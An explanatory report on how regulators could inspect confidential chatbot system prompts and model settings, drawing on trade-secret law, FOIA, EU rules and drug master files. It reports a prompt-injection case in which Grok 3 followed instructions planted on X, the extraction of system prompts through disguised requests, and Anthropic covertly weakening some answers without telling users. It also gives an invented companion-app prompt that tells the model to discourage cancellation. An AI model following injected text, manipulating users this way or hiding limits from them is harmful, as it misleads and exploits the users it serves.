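# How regulators can read confidential AI operator instructions and model settings without publishing them

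## Operator instructions, model settings and who holds them

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The developer is the company that trains the model and makes it available. Operators are the many other businesses that build products on the same models, from bank help desks to companion apps. They steer the model mainly through operator instructions, also called the system prompt. These are written in ordinary language and give the model a character, a purpose and some rules. The operator's software sends them to the model before the user's first message. Users normally don't see them, and many companies treat them as a trade secret.

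Drug, pesticide and gambling regulators have long had to read material that its owners will not publish. How far their methods apply to AI depends on what there is to read and who holds it. The model configuration is everything besides the user's message that determines how a deployed model behaves. It includes the operator's instructions, model version, filters, routing, tools, retrieved documents and sampling settings.

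### From the user's message to the answer

Take an invented companion app with a character called Mira. Its operator instructions might contain this passage:

> You are Mira, FIRST_NAME's closest friend. When FIRST_NAME wants to end a chat, bring up something you have been waiting to tell them. If DAYS_TO_RENEWAL is below 4, say how much you would miss them. Do not explain how to cancel unless they ask twice.

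A consumer regulator would want to read nearly all of that, because users can't see it and any single reply it produces could look like ordinary friendliness.

Suppose a user types that she is thinking of deleting the app. The operator's server starts from a template, a text with blanks for details such as her name and the days left on her subscription, and fills them in. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stores the prompts for its chatbot Grok as such templates, and Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noted in December 2024 that Grok's prompt opened with the user's name, handle and location. The operator's server then adds tool descriptions, short texts that explain which outside programs the model can call and when. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) lists 23 named tools for the chat app of Claude, Anthropic's model, including web search,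 weather and recipes.

The model's input may also include notes from the user's earlier chats ("memory") and passages that a search program retrieves because they seem relevant. Strangers may have written the retrieved text. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted instructions on the social network X next to a nonsense keyword. Grok 3, which searched X when answering, followed those instructions whenever a user's message contained the keyword, as Willison described.

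The model receives all this as one long text, but requests don't always go to the same model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with safeguards that sent some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 percent for tasks the safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of routing.

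Sampling settings also affect the answer by controlling how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Another parameter switches xAI's Grok 4 Fast between reasoning at length and answering directly, without changing its trained weights. Finally, an output filter may block or replace the finished answer before the user sees it.

### Who holds which layer

One company can run this whole chain, as xAI largely does with Grok on X, but often several share it. In June 2026, the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that usefully separates four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes them. A developer designs or trains the model. A host, which the clause confusingly calls the "System Operator", runs it on cloud servers. An integrator adapts the model to a particular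 use through system prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails. A service provider delivers the finished product to users. The business behind an app like Mira would usually be both integrator and service provider, while the developer and host would be other companies.

Contracts differ, but a common split for such an app would look like this:

| Layer | In the Mira example | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
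| Operator instructions and persona | The passage about Mira, with its blanks | Integrator |
| Tool descriptions | When to send the user a notification | Integrator; the developer for built-in tools |
| Retrieved documents | Help pages, web results | Integrator, its suppliers, or strangers |
| Memory | Notes on the user's earlier chats | Service provider |
| Routing and filters | A rule that sends messages about self-harm to another model | Developer or host, sometimes the service provider |
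| Sampling settings | How varied Mira's wording is | Integrator, within limits set by the host |
| Trained behaviour | The model's weights | Developer |

An operator could therefore hand over every file it owns without giving a regulator all the instructions the model receives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's grading of nine AI companies, lists "injected prefix prompts" that xAI adds in front of requests reaching Grok through its API, the channel by which other companies' software uses a model. An operator building on Grok does not write that text. OpenAI publishes an order of authority for its models that puts its own rules first, then the instructions of businesses using the API, then the user's requests, so the effect of an operator's instructions depends partly on higher-ranking text that the operator did not write.

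When a request to Claude Fable 5 touched on cybersecurity or biology, the user was told that a less powerful model would answer. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that for requests about building frontier AI, Anthropic weakened the answers without telling the user. The company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and said it affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. After a day of protest, it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make these safeguards visible. An inspector who read only operators' instructions could not have found the practice, because it was in a layer that belonged to the developer.

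A developer may also not know what instructions its model is running under. When it releases the model's weights for anyone to download, the host or user chooses the system prompt, as the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) pointed out for DeepSeek and Meta.

### How these texts differ from a drug formula

Mira's instructions are in plain language, so a regulator can read them in under a minute. If they leaked, a competitor could paste them into its own app the same afternoon. A leaked drug formula would be less immediately useful, because a competitor would need a chemist to read it and a factory to use it.

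The texts also change fast. xAI altered Grok's instructions at least four times between 4 and 15 July 2025, partly to stop the chatbot from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. That pace was probably not typical. Claude's published prompts change more slowly. The prompt for Haiku 4.5 is dated 15 October 2025 and was revised on 18 January 2026. Even that pace would mean several filings a year for each model, and a company that tests wordings on live users could easily change them every week.

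The same product can also have many versions of its instructions. If Mira has four personalities, three age bands, two subscription plans and a web search that users can turn on or off, the operator has 48 versions of the text before filling in any names. Such a product has no single "system prompt" for a regulator to request. The template, with the rules for filling it, is closer to what the regulator needs.

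Finally, users can sometimes extract the text from the product itself, whereas patients can't learn how a drug is manufactured by taking it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency* described uncovering hidden prompts as something of a hobby among people who try to break chatbots' restrictions. One user even extracted text that was not in any prompt, a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) on the intended character of Claude 4.5 Opus. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic and had been used in training, so the model was reproducing it from its weights.

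Extraction is an unreliable source, though. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to show its prompt. The app may simply have failed to display certain characters, or Heavy may have run a search and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. Willison concluded that outsiders had no way to tell. A regulator could treat an extracted prompt as a good reason to ask questions, but would need the operator's own records to prove anything.

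### The cases that made hidden instructions a public matter

In February 2025 users of X noticed a new line in Grok's instructions, which xAI let users read: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should. He was right in the narrow sense that outsiders caught the change because they could read the instructions, but nobody inside xAI had stopped it beforehand.

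The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, one that called for a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI said the change broke internal policies but did not say what had happened to those responsible. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) remarked on how closely this explanation followed the one from February. xAI promised a review step for prompt changes and put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for code. Anthropic had published its prompts the previous August, although Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system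 prompts* (2025) called xAI's release a first for a frontier AI company.

The July incident tested that remedy and is the most instructive of the three for regulators. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison connected the two events on 10 July, as anyone with the public file could have done.

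xAI gave a different account late on 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July an update to "an upstream code path" had pulled a set of old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran experiments to isolate the wording at fault and settled on three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". When Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts, it wasn't there. xAI had been updating the public copy by hand.

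If xAI's account is right, the published prompt differed from the one in use within two months of the company's promise of openness, and careful readers had been studying the wrong sentence. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could explain so much. He argued that other companies' models don't produce Nazi content after a small change of wording, which suggests that part of the cause lay in the trained model. Both explanations could be true, and a regulator with only the prompt could not have decided between them.

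Meta's case involved a different kind of document, a leaked internal text of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on it on 14 August 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the report among the winning work. The standards allowed Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to produce false medical information. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta left other passages that Reuters had flagged in place and declined to hand over the updated version. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US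 Senator Markey (2025) then asked for a copy of the document by 29 September.

Meta wrote these standards for the staff and contractors who build and train its chatbots, not as operator instructions, so an authority entitled only to system prompts would never have received them. They were more informative than most prompts because they included examples of which answers Meta would accept. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, found it understandable that Meta kept the document confidential, but considered such documents among the best available guides to how these systems are likely to behave.

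### What companies publish now

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their deployed models. The institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The index's previous edition, labelled Winter 2025, listed the same two publishers.

Outside readers can see at least one of OpenAI's prompts, though not ChatGPT's. In April 2026 Willison linked to the base instructions for Codex, the company's coding tool.

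Anthropic has published prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps the old versions online. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, turned the archive into a version history so that anyone can compare successive prompts. But Anthropic still leaves out a lot. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, according to its *System prompts* page. Chats with search turned on use other, unpublished versions. Anthropic also omits tool descriptions and the prompts for the work tools Claude Cowork and Claude Code, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

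xAI's repository covers more kinds of product, including the Grok bot on X and the text it adds to API requests. But when the Future of Life Institute closed its evidence on 3 June 2026, the last update dated from December 2025. The institute's list of its contents names prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, while the model under review was Grok 4.1. After July 2025, a reader has little reason to assume that a file six months old matches what is running.

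Some developers have agreed to show an authority information they don't publish. Under Measure 7.1 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed its safety chapter, and Meta has declined. The measure applies to developers and their models, so it doesn't cover the maker of an app like Mira. The institute's index doesn't cover app makers either.

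## When a prompt is a trade secret and what a government may do with it

If a regulator asks for Mira's operator instructions, the company will probably claim that they are a trade secret. The company may be right, but trade secret status alone wouldn't stop the regulator from reading them. In the United States, the harder legal questions arise when an authority wants to publish what it has read.

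### The legal test applied to Mira

US federal law sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by "proper means". Hattingh (2025) writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that virtually any information can qualify if it meets these conditions, and includes system prompts among the likely candidates at AI companies.

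The maker of Mira could meet the first condition fairly easily. It could limit which employees see the prompt, have them sign confidentiality agreements and add a filter that stops the app from reciting it. Whether it meets the second depends on which part of the prompt is in question. "You are Mira, FIRST_NAME's closest friend" is worth almost nothing to a competitor, because any companion app could have a similar line. Several pages of tested wording that keep the character consistent over months of chats might be worth a lot.

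The instruction not to explain how to cancel is a harder case. Much of its value to the company comes from users not knowing about it, but under the statute, the only value that counts comes from keeping information from people who could profit by using it. The company could reply that competitors would copy the instruction if they saw it. That may be true, so a court might protect even this instruction as a trade secret, but that wouldn't affect whether the practice broke consumer law.

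The phrase "proper means" is hard to apply to prompts because users can sometimes extract them from the product. Talking a chatbot into reciting its instructions resembles both reverse engineering (working out how a product is made by studying it), which the statute treats as proper, and misrepresentation, which it treats as improper.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical research. In February 2025 it sued a Montreal competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Mullie had registered with someone else's US medical identification number and sent the chatbot dozens of disguised requests for its system prompt. The company called the prompt one of its "crown jewels". To show that it had protected the text, it cited confidentiality agreements,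 encryption, physical security and safeguards built into the chatbot.

OpenEvidence accepted that companies test each other's products, and compared this to a soda maker buying a competitor's drink and tasting it. It argued that extracting the prompt was more like sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued first that OpenEvidence had never identified the secret. OpenEvidence had not shown the prompt to the court even under seal (in a file closed to the public), and had described it with words such as "blueprint" and "brain". Pathway argued that because Anthropic and others publish their prompts, OpenEvidence had to explain what made its own prompt special. Pathway also argued that it had obtained nothing. It said that Mullie had one 15-minute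 chat, in which the chatbot kept replying that his questions were outside its scope. It added that he had used his real name and, as a Canadian doctor, had no US number to enter.

Pathway did not argue that a prompt stops being secret if the product will recite it, a defence that would have fitted badly with its claim that the chatbot had recited nothing. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), writing about the cases, asked whether details that a model freely provides can still be a trade secret. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treated this as a question about what is "readily ascertainable" and noted that the Pathway case left it unanswered.

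The defence is fairly persuasive if a single plain question is enough to produce the prompt. Asking a chatbot questions is normal use, and an owner who lets it give the text to any stranger has hardly taken reasonable measures to protect it. The defence is weaker if the user needed false credentials and dozens of disguised requests, because the law doesn't require perfect security. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), about a program that collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website, is a partial precedent. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that collecting so many quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single one. But once someone posts a whole prompt where competitors can read it, the secret is probably lost, even if the owner has a claim against the person who extracted it.

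OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

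The Doximity case began in June 2025 with similar claims. In September, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss it, saying that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 20 October that the two companies had settled. That was the last of the three suits, so none of them will produce a trial verdict on whether an extracted prompt is still a trade secret.

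Pathway's first argument matters more to a regulator. A company that says "our prompt is secret" has not said which part is secret or why. An authority that can read the prompt in confidence can ask the company to mark the secret lines and give reasons, as a later section discusses. The company may also claim secrets beyond the prompt. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* notes that OpenEvidence also considered its handling of near-identical questions and its weighting of medical sources to be secrets, and those could belong to other layers of the model configuration.

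### Why an earlier promise decided the Monsanto case

Companies can share trade secrets with employees and suppliers without losing them because those people have a duty to keep them confidential. An official with the same duty can read a prompt without destroying its value, but publishing it ends the secrecy permanently. Publication therefore raises a question under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it.

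The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to send test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress had allowed the agency to use one company's data when assessing a competitor's product, and to publish health and safety data. Monsanto objected to both. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets were property, and then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected for each set of data, which depended on when the company submitted it.

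| When Monsanto filed the data | What the law provided at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | EPA would keep data marked as trade secrets confidential | Use or publication could be a taking |
| From October 1978 | EPA could use the data and publish health and safety findings | No taking |

Monsanto had invested in the second group of data while the law promised secrecy, so the government could not withdraw that promise without paying compensation. Monsanto knew that EPA might publish some of the third group, but filed it anyway because it wanted permission to sell its products.

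The Court threw out a lower court's order blocking the law, because Monsanto could seek payment afterwards, first through the law's arbitration scheme and then by suing the government. Even for the data covered by the promise, Monsanto could seek only money and could not stop EPA from going ahead. Hattingh therefore overstates the result in describing the Court as having struck down part of the law.

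### Two judges with two reasons in Philip Morris

Eighteen years later, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit went further to protect secrecy. It invalidated a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish them where this could reduce risks to public health. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but, as Hattingh explains, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from American law's history of letting tobacco companies keep this information to themselves.

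The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law failed, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. One reasoned that publishing a trade secret destroys the whole property right and is therefore automatically a taking. The other thought that rule should apply only to land, and used the balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City*, a 1978 case about building above a railway station. That test weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and Massachusetts lost under it too.

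Under the first judge's view, the government would have to pay whenever it forced a company to make a real trade secret public, however good its reasons. Under the second, publication might not be a taking if the danger to users were serious and the company had little reason to expect secrecy. Other courts can choose either approach, since neither had a majority.

For prompts, the balancing test looks fairly favourable to regulators, because operators can't point to a long history of legal protection for chatbot instructions and two leading developers publish theirs. But expectations of secrecy can form quickly. Hattingh warned that state AI bills in 2025 would let developers black out anything they considered a trade secret, with no procedure for contesting the redactions. After ten years under such rules, companies could argue that they had relied on them.

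### xAI's challenge to California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to post a summary of the data they use to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether it contains personal information. The law has no exception for trade secrets. It doesn't cover operator instructions, but a law that made companies publish prompts would face many of the same objections.

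xAI, which publishes its own system prompts, sued three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its two takings arguments resemble the two opinions in *Philip Morris*: publication would destroy its property outright, and the law would fail the balancing test in any case. It also argued that the law was too vague and violated free speech by compelling the company to talk about how it builds its models.

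In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh thought the first takings argument looked weak. He knew of no one who had won a trade-secret case with it. One judge in *Philip Morris* accepted the theory, but the majority did not. He also doubted that a summary would reveal much, because a developer can disclose that it filters its data without describing a new method for doing so.

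On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he complained of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Pathway had made a similar complaint about OpenEvidence, which it said had claimed a secret without showing what it was. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that Bernal also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win.

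xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime, and Bernal has paused proceedings in his own court. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. California replied that the company still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end.

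The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a clear ruling would leave the takings question open. A win for California also would not show that a state could make operators publish their prompts, because AB 2013 requires a high-level summary, while a published prompt would reveal exact wording that a competitor could copy. Hattingh noted that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions and recipes than for general descriptions. He also conceded, in xAI's favour, that showing the information to regulators might serve some of the public interest without publication. That concession helps a consumer regulator that mainly wants to read Mira's instructions.

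### What US officials may do with a file they hold

Once a federal agency has a copy of Mira's prompt, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the agency can refuse if one of the Act's exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and other confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a company. Regulators often call this wider category confidential business information (CBI) and refer to the company that files it as the submitter. Even if Mira's maker failed to prove that the prompt was a trade secret, the agency could therefore still withhold it from a journalist.

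The Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold business information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the national food-stamp programme received from it. Courts had long required proof that releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

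An agency might withhold a two-year-old prompt under FOIA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, even if no competitor would want it. A 2016 amendment makes that harder to justify, because the agency must foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about how much of the old competitive-harm test this requirement restores.

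An agency can make it easier to publish parts of a prompt by announcing its plans before companies file. Suppose its filing form states that it will publish a prompt's rules on self-harm and cancellation but keep the rest confidential. A company would then struggle to show that it had received any assurance that those rules would stay private. The notice would also weaken a later claim under *Monsanto*, since the company would have known the terms when it filed.

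Exemption 4 lets an agency refuse a request but does not itself forbid release. The prohibition comes mainly from the Trade Secrets Act, under which federal employees who reveal confidential business information without legal authority risk a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. Congress can authorize disclosure by statute, as it did for pesticide safety data. The Act doesn't bind the staff of a state attorney general, who work under the state's own secrecy and public-records laws.

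If a federal agency decides to release a file, the submitter can sue to stop it. The Supreme Court allowed such suits, known as reverse-FOIA suits, in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify the submitter before release and consider its objections. The judge usually reviews the agency's reasons rather than deciding the question afresh. Even a weak suit can delay publication for months, so an agency that wants to warn Mira's users should probably describe the cancellation practice in its own words instead of releasing the prompt.

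Some agencies can better protect the material they collect from disclosure. A statute exempts from FOIA any material that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, obtains by compulsory demand in an investigation. A company would have less reason to resist giving its prompt to the FTC than to an agency that could rely only on Exemption 4.

### Article 78 and the trade agreements

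Article 78 of the EU's AI Act governs how officials handle confidential material. It has applied since August 2025 and covers the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must also keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

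Critics object that the article favours companies, and its text partly supports them. A company can dispute whether each item is strictly necessary, but the article gives no procedure for an authority or a member of the public to dispute whether the item is really secret. Its main exception refers to another EU law, which protects journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing. The article has no general rule requiring disclosure of important safety information.

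The duty to delete could cause particular trouble with operator instructions because they change often. If an authority read Mira's prompt in March, found nothing wrong and deleted its copy, it would have nothing to compare with the version that harmed a user in September. The authority could argue that it still needed the March copy for supervision, but it would be safer to state that purpose when it requested the prompt.

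However, Article 78 does not let a company refuse a lawful request merely because the answer is secret. Other parts of the Act let authorities demand documents and, under stricter conditions, source code. A strong duty of confidence makes those powers easier to defend. The criticism therefore seems right about public access but weaker as an objection to officials reading the files.

Trade agreements add a smaller complication. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each country from demanding source code as a condition of selling software from the other two. It makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding, with safeguards against leaks. It is unclear whether instructions in plain English count as source code, although OpenEvidence repeatedly called its own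 "system prompt code". If they did, an inspector's request for Mira's prompt would fit the exception fairly well, but a rule requiring every foreign operator to file its prompts before launch would fit less easily.

### Whether a licence can require a company to give up secrecy

Under *Monsanto*, a government may be able to avoid the takings problem by offering a licence, announcing that it may publish part of what applicants file, and letting companies decide whether to apply. According to Musser, some intellectual property scholars think this is enough, because a company loses nothing it was entitled to expect if the law never guaranteed secrecy. Hattingh makes a similar argument about AB 2013, which California can present as a condition of doing business in the state. He finds the argument much weaker for models released before the law, since their developers can no longer choose to stay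 out.

Other scholars reply that the choice isn't real. Under the doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions", a government can't always make people give up a constitutional right in return for a permit. Otherwise, any state could avoid the Takings Clause by requiring a licence and granting it only to companies that hand over the secret. Massachusetts could also have argued that tobacco companies were free to sell their cigarettes elsewhere, but a court still struck down its law.

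The Supreme Court narrowed *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The government argued that growers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that a licence to sell dangerous chemicals was a valuable benefit the government could exchange for information, but that ordinary trade in produce was not such a benefit.

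A court would have to decide whether a chatbot is more like the pesticide or the raisins. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is arguably closer to the pesticide, while a recipe assistant is closer to the raisins and Mira is somewhere in between. A state might avoid the question by offering a benefit companies can do without, such as protection from certain lawsuits, in return for disclosure. An operator that preferred secrecy could decline and stay in business, which makes the exchange look much more voluntary.

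Musser also recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation. The First Circuit invalidated all of the Massachusetts law, which had none, while the pesticide law, which sent disputes to arbitration, survived. Arbitrators might struggle to value Mira's personality, but a prompt the company had already replaced would probably be worth little.

Because operators rewrite their prompts often, a change in disclosure rules would also be easier to time than it was for pesticides. Monsanto's test data stayed useful for years, so a change in the law applied to files the company had submitted under the old promise. If a legislature announced today that it would publish certain parts of any prompt written from next year onwards, most operators would rewrite theirs within months of the rule taking effect, knowing the new terms.

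## Formula files that only the regulator reads

Mira's maker can show a regulator its own instructions, but the filters and routing rules around them may belong to the developer, which may not want operators to read them. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that sells blood-pressure tablets often buys the active ingredient from a supplier. The regulator needs to see how the ingredient is made, but the supplier keeps its process secret from rivals and also from customers, who could stop buying if they knew it.

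### A file the customer never sees

In the United States, a supplier can send details of its process directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a drug master file, though no law requires it to submit one. FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989) sets out the procedure. The agency checks the file's format and contents and gives it a number, but does not otherwise read it.

When a drug maker wants to use the ingredient, the supplier writes the FDA a letter of authorization. The letter names the drug maker and the product, lists the sections or pages the FDA may consult, and states that the file is current. The drug maker includes a copy of the letter in its own application, which prompts the FDA to read the file. If reviewers find a problem, they send the details to the supplier and tell the drug maker only the general subject. For example, the drug maker might learn that the FDA has a question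 about impurities, but not which reaction produces them.

The supplier must warn customers of relevant changes early enough for them to amend their applications. It must also report once a year what has changed and who may rely on the file. The FDA can close a file if the supplier stops reporting.

The FDA approves or disapproves applications, never master files, so the same file can be good enough for one product and not for another. A trace of solvent might be acceptable in a drug that people take for a week but not in one they take for 20 years. For ingredients in generic drugs, the FDA publishes a list of files that have passed a completeness check, but it warns in *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* that this doesn't replace a full scientific review. A supplier that advertises its master file has therefore shown very little about its quality.

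### Europe's open and restricted parts

A drug maker is responsible for its finished tablets, so it needs to know enough about how its supplier makes the active ingredient to vouch for it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore has suppliers divide the file on the ingredient into two parts. Under EMA's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018), the drug maker receives an "applicant's part" with a flow chart of the process, the purity specification, the test methods and most of the information on impurities. Only the authorities receive the "restricted part", which covers reaction conditions, raw materials and how the supplier developed the process.

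The supplier first decides what goes in the open and restricted parts, but an authority can object and ask it to move information into the open part. The drug maker must know enough to judge whether the specification controls the ingredient's quality. Each part has its own version numbers, so a supplier can tell a customer that the restricted part has changed without explaining how.

### Two files for one chatbot

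For Mira, the developer would file its own layer once, including its filters, its routing rules and any text it adds to the operator's instructions. It would send the regulator a short letter authorizing it to consult that file when examining Mira. The operator would file Mira's template, with the rules for filling it, and cite the developer's file number. The regulator could read the two together, and neither company would see the other's text. A developer with thousands of operators would need only one file and a letter for each operator, and software could issue the letters.

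The European division probably suits chatbots better than the American file does, because an operator can't answer for its product if it doesn't know when the developer's filter intervenes. The developer's file might look like this:

| Developer's layer | What the operator would see | What only the regulator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | The topics they cover and what happens to a blocked answer | Thresholds, word lists and test results |
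| Routing | Which other models may answer | The rule that selects requests |
| Added text | Its subject | Its wording |
| Model version | The version name and date | How the developer tested the change |

Under this division, Anthropic would have had to tell operators that Claude Fable 5 weakened its answers about building frontier AI, even if the method stayed secret.

FDA reviewers open a master file because a drug maker has asked for permission to sell a drug. The maker of an app like Mira generally needs no such permission, so a regulator would need another reason to read the files, such as a complaint or the launch of a companion app for teenagers. The regulator would probably also have to compel developers to file. Drug suppliers file voluntarily because their customers need the information to get drugs approved.

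### Valsartan and the change that met no objection

A regulator needs to read the layers together because harmless parts can be dangerous in combination. That happened with valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient for many generic versions. In November 2011 it approved a new process to increase yield and cut costs, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2018).

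The process used sodium azide, followed by sodium nitrite to destroy any leftover azide. In acid, the nitrite forms nitrous acid. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine when heated. Nitrous acid and dimethylamine react to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals and probably in people. Huahai had an ordinary reason for using each chemical and never added NDMA.

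The company did file the change. Shanley (2018), in *After Valsartan Recalls, Regulators Grapple with Nitrosamine Contamination in APIs*, reported that regulators had no objection. Philippe Andre, an auditor who had inspected the plant, told Shanley that the FDA and the EDQM had "approved" the process. The EDQM, a European body that certifies drug ingredients, had issued a certificate for Huahai's valsartan. "Approved" is too strong for the FDA, which never approves master files.

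Huahai had also given the FDA a misleading description of the change. PharmaCompass' *Valsartan saga* (2018) reported that, according to FDA inspectors, a December 2013 amendment to the master file called the change minor, while the company's internal records classed it as critical. Fierce Pharma's *FDA berates Chinese drugmaker tied to global valsartan recall* noted that the inspectors also found Huahai had done no formal risk assessment of the change.

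### How much NDMA there was, and the estimated risk

On 6 June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai that a test for leftover solvents had found an unknown substance. The substance was NDMA, and by then patients could have been taking contaminated tablets for six years.

EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) gives an average of 60.13 parts per million of NDMA in Huahai's valsartan and 240.1 in the worst batch. The average was about 200 times the interim limit of 0.3 that regulators adopted after the discovery.

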